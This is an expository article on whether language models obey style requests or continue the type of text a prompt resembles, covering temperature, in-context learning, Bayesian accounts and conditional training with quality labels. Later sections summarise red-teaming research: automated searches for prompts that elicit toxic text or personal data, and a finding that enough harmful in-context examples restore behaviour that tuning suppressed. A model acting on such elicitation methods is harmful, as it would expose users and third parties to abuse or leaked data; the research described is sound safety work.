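# Whether language models imitate the style a prompt describes or shows

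## Prompts, mixed-quality training text and sampling temperature

A large language model is a program that continues a given text, called the prompt. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Their output tends to match the style that the prompt describes or shows. For example, a request for a legal brief produces text that reads like one, and a prompt full of slang can produce slang.

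That may be because the model is doing what the user asked, or because it is continuing with the sort of text that usually follows words like those in the prompt. The two explanations usually predict the same output, but they differ on things the user never asked for. If the second is right, a sloppily written prompt could by itself lower the quality of the answer.

### Next-token prediction

Developers train a language model on a very large corpus of existing text, split into tokens. At each position, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token. Most of the text comes from the web. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) reports that 85.3% of the three trillion tokens in Dolma, an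 open corpus, come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

The penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token, and training lowers the average penalty. Minimizing this average is maximum-likelihood estimation, a search for the parameters that make the corpus most probable (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*).

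That penalty doesn't distinguish good writing from bad. As Aboulalaâ points out, a high probability means that a word is typical, not that it is correct. Suppose that in some context 95% of the writers in the corpus spell the next word correctly and 5% misspell it, and that each spelling is one token. A model that gives the two spellings probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 has an average penalty of about 0.20. A model that gives them 0.999 and 0.001 almost never misspells the word, but its average penalty is about 0.35, because the penalty is large each time the misspelling appears in the corpus. Training therefore pushes the model to produce the misspelling about as often as the writers do.

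The same is true of errors of substance. *TruthfulQA* (2021) illustrates this with false claims that people often repeat, using questions for which standard training gives no incentive to answer correctly. It also mentions that models trained on public code repositories learned to produce bugs. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) found toxic text and news from unreliable sources in the training corpora of several models of the time, and got highly toxic continuations from prompts that contained no toxic language. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) adds two more examples, leaked personal details and viewpoints that are over-represented on the web.

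Two of those results are five or six years old, and developers are now more selective about the web text they train on. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model, describes a second stage of training on 100 billion tokens selected for quality, more than a fifth of them from a high-quality subset of Common Crawl. This stage increases the share of high-quality text in the training data, but the model has already trained on lower-quality text by then.

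### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A model that has had only this kind of training is a base model. It treats everything it is given, including an instruction, as text to complete. Given a question, it may produce an answer or three more questions, since the web also contains lists of questions. Barolo ran the same question through the base and tuned versions of a small Mistral model. The base version continued the question as if it were a passage from a document, while the tuned version answered it.

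A base model only predicts text, but it can serve as a crude assistant if the prompt makes helpful text the likely continuation. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to format the input as a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant and let the model write the assistant's next line. One early version put fourteen sample conversations before the user's request.

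An instruction-tuned model is a base model that developers have trained further to do what users ask. The recipe that set the pattern comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, who started from the observation that predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions. They took GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020, and put it through three steps:

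1. Contractors wrote good responses to sample prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to predict them (about 13,000 prompts).
2. Contractors ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings (33,000 prompts).
3. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the first model towards outputs that the reward model scored highly (31,000 prompts).

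Contractors then preferred the tuned model's outputs to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples, so the examples closed part of the gap without any retraining. The contractors were judging whole outputs, though, so their preferences also reflect accuracy and tone, not only how well each model followed instructions. The comparison also doesn't cleanly separate following instructions from using examples, because the tuned model had practised both. Some of the contractors' prompts in its tuning data consisted of an instruction followed by several worked query-and-response pairs.

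With enough examples in the prompt, a large base model may need no tuning for some tasks. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) gave base and tuned models eight worked solutions followed by a grade-school maths problem. The base version of LLaMA3-70B solved 95.4% of the problems and the tuned version 91.5%. The base version of Kimi-K2 also did better than the tuned one (97.9% against 95.8%). A problem counted as solved if any of twenty attempts succeeded, which probably favours whichever model varies its answers more. That is likely to be the base model, for reasons explained below under temperature.

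### Showing a style and describing one

People use "imitation" to mean either that a model copies features of the examples in its prompt or that it reproduces the kind of training text named in the prompt.

Someone who wants a language model to write a review of an electric kettle can describe the style or show it. She can ask the model to write as an appliance engineer would, or as a careless buyer who spent ten seconds on the review. She can also paste in three reviews in the style she wants and leave the fourth for the model to write. The engineer's reviews would include boiling times, wattage and a complaint about the lid hinge, while the careless ones would read like "good kettel, boils water, came late".

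When she shows the style, much of what the model needs is on the page. It can pick up the length, the misspellings and the habit of grumbling about delivery from the pasted reviews, which are in-context examples. When she describes it, there is nothing to copy. Whatever makes the output sound like an engineer or a careless buyer has to come from training, where the model met many texts of each type. (A text type is a kind of training text with a shared source, quality or manner.)

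Reviews are a convenient case because so many exist, written with every level of care. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017) trained a model on over 82 million of them from Amazon. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) showed that naming a type of text can be enough to produce it, using a model with no training on human preferences. Given only the opening "Reviews Rating: 5.0", the model produced praise for a hair product. With the rating changed to 1.0, it produced a complaint about a flimsy phone case, "a complete waste of money". Nobody had trained the model to follow requests about tone, but its training text explicitly included such codes, so they were tied to the text much more tightly than the words "careless buyer" are tied to the reviews that careless buyers write.

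The technical terms for this distinction come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction in words, while a few-shot prompt adds demonstrations, typically 10 to 100 in the paper's experiments. The model's parameters stay fixed throughout. Brown and colleagues called the use of such prompts in-context learning. On TriviaQA, a quiz benchmark, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with the instruction alone, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with several.

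"Learning" may be too strong a word for this. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognises one from training, and the definition in *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, also leaves this open. If the model only recognises the task, the three pasted kettle reviews work the same way as the words "careless buyer" but provide more evidence. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes in-context learning as pattern completion and adds that tuning with human feedback particularly strengthens zero-shot ability. If so, imitating a described style should depend more on tuning than imitating a shown one.

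### Actual temperature

Erratic output has another possible source, and it sits outside the prompt altogether. The model's last layer gives each candidate token a score, called a logit. The decoder, the piece of software that picks the token, turns these scores into probabilities with a setting called temperature:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all the tokens in the vocabulary. This T is the actual temperature. (Writing "temperature 2" in a prompt leaves it where it was.)

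If three tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials at T = 1 are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Setting T to 0.5 doubles every logit before the exponential, and setting it to 2 halves them.

| Temperature | Logit 2 | Logit 1 | Logit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

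Some rows miss 1 by a hundredth because of rounding. Temperature changes the odds between the tokens but not their order. The first token is 7.4 times as likely as the second at T = 0.5, 2.7 times at T = 1 and 1.6 times at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, and as T grows without limit, all tokens become equally likely. Mistral AI's *Temperature*, a page of developer documentation, gives an example in which the prompt asks for the best mythical creature in one word. At zero the answer is always "Dragon", and at 0.2 the first syllable of "Unicorn" becomes possible.

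Raising the sampling temperature moves probability towards tokens that the model rated as unlikely, whatever they are. Developers often describe high temperature as creative and low temperature as accurate, but the formula guarantees neither. The risk of sampling a bad token also accumulates over a long text. Aboulalaâ supposes that implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step, before the temperature is raised. A 500-token text is then almost certain to contain at least one of them, and the model has to continue from it.

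Raising the temperature is therefore a poor way to imitate a careless buyer's review. Such a buyer has consistent faults, such as writing little, misspelling common words and blaming the kettle for the courier's mistakes. A high temperature adds unlikely tokens throughout the text without that consistency. It can also spoil a review written in an engineer's style, while a model can write a convincing careless review at a low temperature.

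How much temperature matters also depends on the model. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o at temperature 1 to pick a uniform random whole number from 1 to 100, and got 42 in 78% of calls. In another test they asked for answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, and got A on all 200 calls, although the same model described the 70/30 split correctly when asked. On some of their tasks the top two logits differed by more than 14. With a gap of 14, 70/30 odds require a temperature T of about 16.5, since exp(14/T) must equal 7/3. The interface allows a maximum of 2, at which the odds are still about 1,100 to 1.

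Tuning appears to be a large part of the cause. Jang and colleagues measured the distance between requested and actual frequencies, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for the worst possible. For OLMo-2, whose developers released every stage, the distance rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after successive rounds of tuning. For a different base model, the distance stayed about the same after extra training on text without instructions. The base models were also unreliable samplers, and the study included no current frontier models, so the exact figures will not apply to those models. But changing the temperature can evidently have very little effect on a tuned model's output.

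### Obeying, continuing, or both

A model that writes in the style a prompt asks for may be obeying the request, continuing a familiar pattern, or both. A base model is fairly clearly continuing a pattern, because it was trained only to continue text. If it appears to obey, that is because obedient text was the likely continuation.

For an instruction-tuned model, the answer is disputed. Marks and colleagues argue that a model learns to simulate many characters in its first training, and that tuning refines one of them, a helpful assistant, whose lines the model then predicts. On this account, the model would still be continuing a pattern, and obedience would be a trait of the character. They are unsure how complete the account is, and Anthropic's shorter summary, *persona selection model*, suggests that longer and more intensive tuning may make future systems less like simulated characters.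 *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026), which compares base models, tuned models and people, suggests a deeper change, reporting that tuning shifts the way models process repeated text from automatic to controlled. However, repetition is only one narrow kind of pattern, and style involves much more.

A prompt that asks for an engineer's kettle review and then shows three careless reviews can distinguish instruction-following from pattern imitation. A model that follows instructions does what the prompt asks, even where the surrounding text points elsewhere, so it would write an expert-sounding review. A model that imitates patterns continues the kind of text the prompt resembles, whatever it asks, so it would write another careless one. Without the careless examples, both would write an expert-sounding review.

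## How a prompt makes one kind of training text more likely

A short formula captures the idea that a model continues the kind of text its prompt resembles. Let c be the prompt, x the text that follows it and z a text type. Then

p(x|c) = Σ_z p(z|c) p(x|c,z)

The first factor, p(z|c), is the probability that a text beginning with c belongs to type z. The second, p(x|c,z), is the probability that such a text continues with x. A person could use the same sum to guess how a review that opens with "good kettel" continues. She would estimate the chances that a careless buyer, an engineer or a kettle seller wrote it, imagine how each would continue, and weight the continuations by those chances.

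The formula is a rule of probability, so it holds for any corpus and any way of sorting the corpus into types. The claim that it also describes language models has to be tested empirically. On this claim, a trained model behaves as if it inferred the type of text from the prompt and then wrote that type, even though it was never given the types.

### A worked example

The first factor comes from Bayes' rule. Each type's prior probability is its share of the corpus. The prompt raises or lowers that probability, depending on how common the prompt's words are in each type. With only two types, the arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds of one type given the prompt equal its prior odds multiplied by how many times more likely the prompt is in that type than in the other.

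Suppose that good reviews make up 20% of a corpus and poor ones 80%, so the odds of a good review are 0.25. (All numbers here are made up.) The label "long-term test" is three times as common in good reviews as in poor ones, so putting it in the prompt raises the odds to 0.75, a probability of 0.43. Advertisers use "top-quality review" so much that it is only half as common in good reviews as in poor ones, though it sounds like a better label. Using it instead lowers the probability from 0.20 to 0.11, so the user would do better with no label at all.

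Examples can be much stronger evidence, because a whole review has many features that differ between the types of training text. If the user pastes in two independent reviews, each ten times more likely to appear in good text, the probability rises to 0.96.

| Prompt contains | Odds of good text | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither label nor examples | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| "Long-term test" | 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 | 0.43 |
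| "Top-quality review" | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 0.11 |
| Two good examples | 0.25 × 10 × 10 = 25 | 0.96 |
| "Top-quality review" and two good examples | 0.125 × 10 × 10 = 12.5 | 0.93 |

With a probability of 0.43, an ideal predictor would write a good review about 43% of the time and a poor one otherwise, rather than a middling review every time. Each word the model writes becomes part of the context for the next, so a first misspelling makes poor text more likely from then on.

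### The argument of Xie and colleagues

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses this kind of inference to explain why in-context examples work. In its example, a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability, even though biographies don't read like this list. They usually follow a person's nationality with an occupation, not another person's name.

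The proposed explanation is that each training document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", which stays the same throughout. To predict the later sentences well, a model has to infer the concept from the earlier ones. It can then infer the concept shared by the examples in a prompt, even though the prompt as a whole looks unlike anything in the training data.

Xie and colleagues proved a version of this for an artificial language. Each concept is a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each step. To produce a training document, one draws a concept and runs its process. A prompt consists of n short examples, drawn separately from one concept θ* and joined by a delimiter such as a line break. After n examples, the evidence for a rival concept θ relative to θ* is

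exp(n · r_n(θ))

where r_n(θ) is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r_n settles at a negative number, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially and only θ* survives in the sum.

The joins between examples introduce error, because moving from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" is improbable under every concept and may be less improbable under a wrong concept than under the right one. The theorem therefore requires distinguishability, meaning that the evidence within each example against every wrong concept must outweigh this error. Longer examples make this condition easier to meet.

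The guarantee depends on several other assumptions. The model must fit the training distribution exactly, the delimiter must not favour one concept much over another, and each example must begin roughly the way text after a delimiter begins in training. The prompt's concept must also be one of the training concepts and give the prompt a probability above zero. Even then, the guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely many examples.

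To see whether real networks come close, the team trained small networks on about 10 million tokens from five such concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. It stayed flat when the training data contained only one concept, and prompts drawn from concepts outside the training data also failed. The theory does not cover some of the results. A 16-layer network reached 85% accuracy and a 12-layer network 81%, although both predicted the training text about equally well. Reordering the same four examples also changed accuracy by 10 to 40%.

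This is good evidence that next-token prediction can produce inference about hidden types, but weaker evidence about prompts that ask for an engineer's kettle review. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the result is not a theorem about arbitrary prompts in natural language. The result also concerns which token follows which, and nothing in the experiments corresponds to good or bad writing.

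### Why two examples count for less than two

The worked example reaches 0.96 by multiplying ten by ten, which is correct only if the two reviews are independent once the type of text is known. Real examples rarely are. Suppose that all good reviews read like an engineer's, and that one poor review in ten does too, because a copywriter imitated engineers perfectly. A review that reads this way is then ten times likelier in good text than in poor text. But if the user copied both examples from the same page, the copywriter probably wrote both or neither, so the second adds almost no evidence. The odds stay at about 2.5 and the probability at about 0.71.

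Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, put a discount of this sort into an equation:

log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the prior log odds, N is the number of examples, and γ is the strength of the evidence. The discount α lies between 0 and 1. When α is 0, every example counts in full. When α is 0.5, two examples count as 1.41, and the 0.96 falls to 0.87.

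The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small tuned model. The prompts contained up to 128 questions about whether the model would make a given statement, each answered as a persona such as a narcissist would. As the number of examples grew, the probability that the model would answer the next question in character rose slowly, then steeply, and then levelled off. The fitted equation predicted held-out results with a correlation of 0.98. The equation also accounted for activation steering, in which researchers add a vector to the network's internal activations. Steering moved the curve left or right, as a change in the prior would.

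The fit is very close, but it is to averages over many prompts, with only two possible answers. It also doesn't establish why the discount exists. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), which uses a similar equation, attributes the discount to correlated observations. Bigelow and colleagues adopted it because earlier studies had found that predictions improve with context length in this way.

Examples can also point to a pattern the user didn't intend. Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, showed models pairs of numbers with the made-up labels "Baz" and "Rud". A straight line separated the two classes, and when the examples were in random order, Llama3-8B learned roughly where the line was. When the labels strictly alternated, the model gave every new pair the next label in the alternation, regardless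 of the numbers. More complicated orderings had little or no effect. In the formula's terms, the alternating examples had made "a list of alternating labels" the most likely type.

### Do models follow Bayes' rule?

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the stronger claim that models update as the rule requires. Give a model the results of 50 coin flips and ask for the probability of heads on the next one. Then let it invent some further flips before asking again. The invented flips contain no new information about the coin, so a Bayesian predictor's answer must stay the same on average. (Statisticians call this the martingale property.)

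With 25 invented coin flips, most models passed, with GPT-4 the main exception. With 100, failures were more frequent. When the data were draws from a bell curve, every model in the reported test except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The models they tested are now old, but Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) also found in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on the prompt's contents.

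Some newer theory supports the Bayesian reading. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) derives Bayesian limits on performance, but for meta-learning, where training consists of many separate tasks, and web text isn't arranged that way. Goodness of fit doesn't settle the question either. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024), Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues fitted a curve derived from Bayes' rule to the results of seven tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Its average error was 0.163, while three curves with no Bayesian basis had errors between 0.160 and 0.168. They therefore say only that the Bayesian reading is compatible with what models do.

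The exact version of the account is probably false, but imitating a style requires much less than that version claims. A model that is bad at coin flips can still write more carelessly after three careless reviews. The formula is a reasonable guide to which way a prompt shifts the output, but a poor guide to how far.

### Labels, metadata and text better than the corpus

If the account is even roughly right, a label works only as well as it predicted quality in training, regardless of its dictionary meaning. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), each training document began with the web domain it came from, which let models learn more from the same amount of text. Replacing the domains with meaningless hashed strings worked just as well, because the labels helped by grouping documents, which random characters can also do. The paper also reports that training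 with metadata makes models easier to steer, but the comparison with hashed strings covered only how efficiently the models learned.

Developers can create such associations deliberately by training on text with quality labels. A broader proposal is to attach metadata such as date, author and medium to every training document for which developers know them. Users would then set those fields instead of relying on their wording to suggest the right type of text. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for a news article from 2030 can't tell whether the result extrapolates from real news or borrows from science fiction. Setting the medium to "news article" and the date to 2030 would, at least nominally, rule out novels.

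She still wouldn't know how the model extrapolates, since no training document has that date. Gaps in the metadata could also skew the output. If most documents with an author field are academic papers, filling in any author's name will make the output more academic. Training with labels may also make the model worse at handling prompts that lack them. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial grammars and found that metadata made them worse at inferring the hidden type from a short prompt, which is the kind most users write.

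No type of training text matches a request for text better than anything in the corpus. The proof by Xie and colleagues excludes this case by assumption, and their networks failed on concepts that were not in their training data. A prompt that asks for "the greatest kettle review ever written" should make the kinds of text that contain that phrase more likely, and these are presumably adverts and jokes.

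The output can still be better than any single document in some respects. If each writer misspells a different 5% of words, a model that always picks the most likely token will spell them all correctly. That improvement comes from the low sampling temperature, not from the request. Xie and colleagues also suggest that a model might recombine what it knows, for instance by pairing content and a form that it has seen separately but never together. It might then be able to write a review with an engineer's thoroughness and a great essayist's style, even if no such review exists.

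### Does tuning only choose among text types?

The account so far describes a model trained only to predict a corpus, but the models people use have also had instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. The main objection is that this further training changes the outputs in ways that don't match any mixture of training texts.

Supervised tuning, the usual first step of post-training, is the easier case. The model still learns to predict text, so the contractors' responses are one more type of text, possibly a new one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) notes that demonstrations that contain more than the original data can lead to behaviour the original data would not have produced.

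Reinforcement learning has no text to copy. In its common form, it raises a reward r(x) while a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its starting point. The ideal result multiplies the probability of each output by exp(r(x)/β) and rescales the total to 1. Applied to the mixture formula, this changes both factors:

q(z|c) ∝ p(z|c) w_z

q(x|c,z) = p(x|c,z) exp(r(x)/β) / w_z

Here q is the tuned model and w_z is the average of exp(r(x)/β) over the continuations that type z would give. The first line is the change in which type the model chooses. The second is the change in the texts within that type, which disappears only if they all earn the same reward. For example, if the reward favours long reviews, the engineer's type becomes more likely, because engineers write longer reviews than careless buyers. But the longest of the engineers' reviews also become more likely within that type,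 so the tuned model may write longer reviews than almost any engineer would. GPT-4o's preference for 42 as a random number looks like a distortion of this second kind.

The account is informative only for types of text that one could name in advance. If one could answer counterexamples by narrowing the types, down to one for each text, any output would fit some mixture of types.

Tuning may mostly shift which type of text the model produces. The best-known version of this view is the superficial alignment hypothesis, from the paper *LIMA*. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in its initial training, and that tuning teaches it which format to use with people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, calls this wrong because tuning does much more than adjust style. It instead describes tuning as drawing out abilities the base model already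 has. In its example, a model's benchmark average rose from 35 to 48 when the developers changed little except the tuning.

The measurements support a view in between. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measured how much extra information a model needs to reach a given score. The base version of SmolLM3, a small open model, needed about 6 gigabytes to reach its best score on grade-school maths. For tuned models, more than about a kilobyte made almost no difference. Tuning also raised the best scores, from 58.4% to 82.8% in maths and from 49.6% to 70.5% in following instructions, but the tuning data included training material for both benchmarks, which may explain part of the effect. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) gave base models only the shallow part of what tuning had taught. That was enough for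 safe and non-toxic answers, but the models still fell short of tuned models in maths and truthfulness.

Arora and colleagues tested the reply most directly, because their curve has separate parameters for the prior of each type and for what the model has learned about it. In toy networks, a little supervised tuning mainly changed the prior. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse outputs, also changed what the model had learned. In Llama 3.1 8B, tuning had made harmful behaviour less likely at the start, but enough harmful examples in the prompt brought it back.

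That last result shows that tuning had hidden the behaviour without removing it, as the selection view predicts. It is much weaker evidence about whether tuning adds anything new. Arora and colleagues also suggest that the knowledge survived because tuning used so little computing power compared with the first training. Developers have since put far more computing power into reinforcement learning, and Marks and colleagues consider it an open question how this affects their own, similar account.

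The two views lead to different predictions about the kettle reviews. If tuning only shifts the choice of type, careless examples should eventually overcome a request for an engineer's review. Say that tuning has cut the odds of careless text to 1 to 1,000, and each careless example multiplies them by ten. It would then take three independent examples to make the odds even, or nine if α = 0.5. Asking for a "top-quality review" should still tend to produce advertising copy, and spelling mistakes in the request should make the review worse.

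If tuning has changed more than the model's prior over kinds of text, a label in the prompt should affect the output according to its meaning, and the model should ignore mistakes in the prompt. It might never imitate careless examples that conflict with the label, however many the user adds. But selection among kinds of training text could also explain some of this, since tuning data may well contain sloppy requests with excellent answers. Tests that set the label against the examples and vary the number of examples provide better evidence. They produce a curve showing how often the model follows the examples as their number grows. A change in the prior alone shifts this curve sideways without changing its final level, while a deeper change alters its shape or lowers the level at which it flattens out.

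## Models trained on text labelled good or bad

A user who asks for a "top-quality review" has to guess whether those words accompanied good writing in the training text. Researchers can remove the guesswork by labelling the text themselves. They score each piece, mark it as good or bad, and train a base model on all of it. If the model writes better after the good mark, it can't be obeying an instruction, because nobody has trained it to follow any.

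### Conditional training

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used this method, conditional training, to get less objectionable text out of base models. The basic idea is older. Keskar and colleagues, for example, had already trained a model on text with codes for its source or star rating. Korbak and colleagues used the label to say how good the text was, and put one before every sentence or line of code. They found that this worked substantially better than labelling whole documents. The procedure has four steps:

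1. A program splits each document into segments and scores each one.
2. It puts a special "good" token before each segment whose score reaches a threshold, and a "bad" token before each of the others.
3. The model trains on all of this text by ordinary next-token prediction. A random 1% of the sentences have no token, so that the model also sees some plain text.
4. To generate, the researchers start the text with the good token and stop the decoder from ever choosing the bad one.

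They tried it on three tasks, each with an automatic scorer.

| Task | Scorer | What gets the bad token |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Detoxify, a classifier of toxic comments | Sentences with a toxicity probability above 0.00056 |
| Personal information | Scrubadub, a detector of names, addresses, phone numbers and so on | Sentences with any detected item |
| Python style | pycodestyle, a checker for Python's official style guide | Lines with any violation |

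A sentence gets the bad token unless the classifier estimates its chance of being toxic at below about 1 in 1,800, so "bad" means something like "not obviously harmless" and covers far more than abuse.

Each model had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.3 billion tokens, which is tiny by current standards.

### What the good token changed

The team sampled 4,096 short texts from each model and ran the same scorers on them. The average toxicity probability was 0.0141 for a model trained on the same text without labels. When the model trained with labels was given the good token, the average was 0.0011, about a thirteenth as high. The score was still falling when training ended.

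A perfect predictor would probably have done even better, since every training sentence that followed a good token scored 0.00056 or less. This comparison is rough because the team scored whole samples instead of single sentences, and in this task only the start of each sample had a good token.

Detoxify both labelled the training text and scored the results. The model may therefore have learned partly what Detoxify classifies as toxic, which isn't quite the same as what people find offensive.

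Korbak and colleagues also tried filtering out the bad text. They trained models on only the documents with the best average scores, repeating them to keep the number of training tokens equal. Filtering competed well with conditional training and beat it on Python style. But on personal information and Python style, filtering also moved the model's predictions furthest from those of a much stronger model. The team used this distance as a rough sign of lost ability. Conditional training was the only method that no other labelled or filtered approach beat at both avoiding bad text and staying close to the stronger model in any of the three tasks.

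The loss of ability was small for prose and larger for code. After further training on a set of language-understanding tasks, the toxicity models averaged 72.1 with ordinary training, 71.4 with conditional training and 71.0 with filtering. For the personal-information models, conditional training scored slightly higher than ordinary training (72.5 against 72.1). On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, conditional training scored lower. Only filtering matched ordinary training there, and only when the model had 100 attempts at each problem. Conditional training also made the output a little less varied.

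Labels worked better when they were used from the start of training than when they were added late. Models trained with labels throughout produced 0.0013 items of personal information per character, compared with 0.0018 when labels were added halfway through and 0.0023 when they were added for about the last tenth. The team also tried reinforcement learning as a final stage, but left it out because it did worse than supervised tuning. Developers have improved reinforcement learning a great deal since then, so this result is weak evidence about current post-training.

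### When the prompt contradicts the label

Korbak and colleagues also looked for prompts that would make the models misbehave. They had InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned model, write candidate prompts over ten rounds, with the more successful ones serving as examples for the next round. The conditionally trained model received the good token before each hostile prompt, so the token and the prompt's wording pointed to different kinds of text.

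The label had a large effect on toxicity. The worst prompts found for the ordinary model were strings of swearing, and its replies to them had an average toxicity probability of 0.96. For the conditionally trained model, the worst prompts were mostly insults, and the average was 0.16. Averaged over all the prompts found, the conditionally trained model's scores on toxicity and personal information were as low as a tenth of the ordinary model's, but they were still rising after ten rounds.

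For personal information, the worst prompt for the model trained with labels was a list of five email addresses. The model's replies contained 0.058 detected items per character, or about one for every 17 characters, so it must have written little except more email addresses despite the label. The worst prompt for the ordinary model was "Twitter:", which led to 0.036 items per character. These figures don't show that labels made the problem worse, because the search ran separately for each model.

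This case is useful because the model had almost never seen a good token followed by five email addresses. In training, a sentence with an address had the bad token whenever the detector spotted the address. Here the token and the addresses conflicted, and the model's output matched the addresses. This is what one would expect if the model treats both the label and the prompt's wording as evidence about the text.

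To protect the label from this kind of pressure, *Steerable by Design* (2026) proposes replacing the single good or bad token with a large set of features of the upcoming text. These enter the model through their own encoder, which the text can't alter. In the paper's example, a few Reddit-like sentences in a prompt could put an ordinary model into a "Reddit mode", while a model that receives the text's source as a separate input doesn't have to infer it.

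That should stop the prompt from overwriting the label, but the prompt will still influence the output, because the next word depends on the preceding words as well as on the label. For example, five email addresses in a row would still be strong evidence that a sixth is coming.

### Labels that speed up learning

Later studies mostly used labels to help the model learn more from the same text, rather than to steer its output. A label can have either effect without the other. It speeds up learning if a model trained with it does better on tests after the same amount of training, and it steers if changing the label changes the output.

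The main result on speed comes from *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, which used web domains as labels. The documents included these labels for the first 90% of training. The last 10% used plain text so that the model would also work without labels. The model was trained to predict only the documents, not the labels.

A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens of labelled web text, averaged 56.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training. An ordinary model reached 56.7 only after 240 billion tokens, which is the basis for the paper's claim that labels save a third of the data. Models with 600 million, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters also improved. But each result comes from a single training run, and a one-point gain is not large.

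Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) compared several kinds of label, including quality scores, in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Depending on the model, each labelled page began with its full web address, a score from 0 to 5 for educational value, its topic and format (such as "health" and "knowledge article"), or a combination of these. A tenth of the text had no label.

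Only adding the address improved the model's scores. With five worked examples in the prompt, the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8 on nine benchmarks, compared with 46.7 for ordinary training, 46.6 for quality scores and 46.7 for topics and formats. The address model matched the ordinary model's final level after 60 billion tokens. Adding the quality score to the address lowered the average to 46.1. Fan and colleagues also tried the earlier recipe, with plain text at the end, and found no improvement on average.

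Quality scores can speed up learning when they are fine-grained. FineWeb-Edu is already a selection of good text, so a coarse score may not have separated its documents very well. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), models trained with finer scores needed only 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion, the same saving Fan and colleagues had found for addresses. Coarse scores placed before the text made no noticeable difference. Since hashed strings had worked as well as real domains, learning seems to depend on how finely the labels group the documents rather than on whether they describe quality.

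Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li ran an early experiment of this kind in 2024, using artificial data. They mixed invented biographies with unrelated junk text and tested how many of the biographical facts a model could remember. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* describes a special token placed before the biographies, while *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* describes a token that marks the junk documents. Either token would distinguish the two groups. The model remembered more with the token, presumably because it could use less of its capacity on the junk. The experiment measured only what the model stored, so it doesn't show that the model writes better when the token is in the prompt.

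### Labels that steer the output

Korbak and colleagues had already shown that a label can strongly steer a model's output without making the model more capable. Similarly, the topic and format labels that Fan and colleagues tested could change what the model wrote, though they didn't speed up learning.

The test of this used 50 prompts on health and 50 on history. Each model continued the prompts in three ways: without a label, with a label, and with an amplified label. Amplification compares the model's logits with and without the label and exaggerates the difference:

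z = z_without + γ (z_with − z_without)

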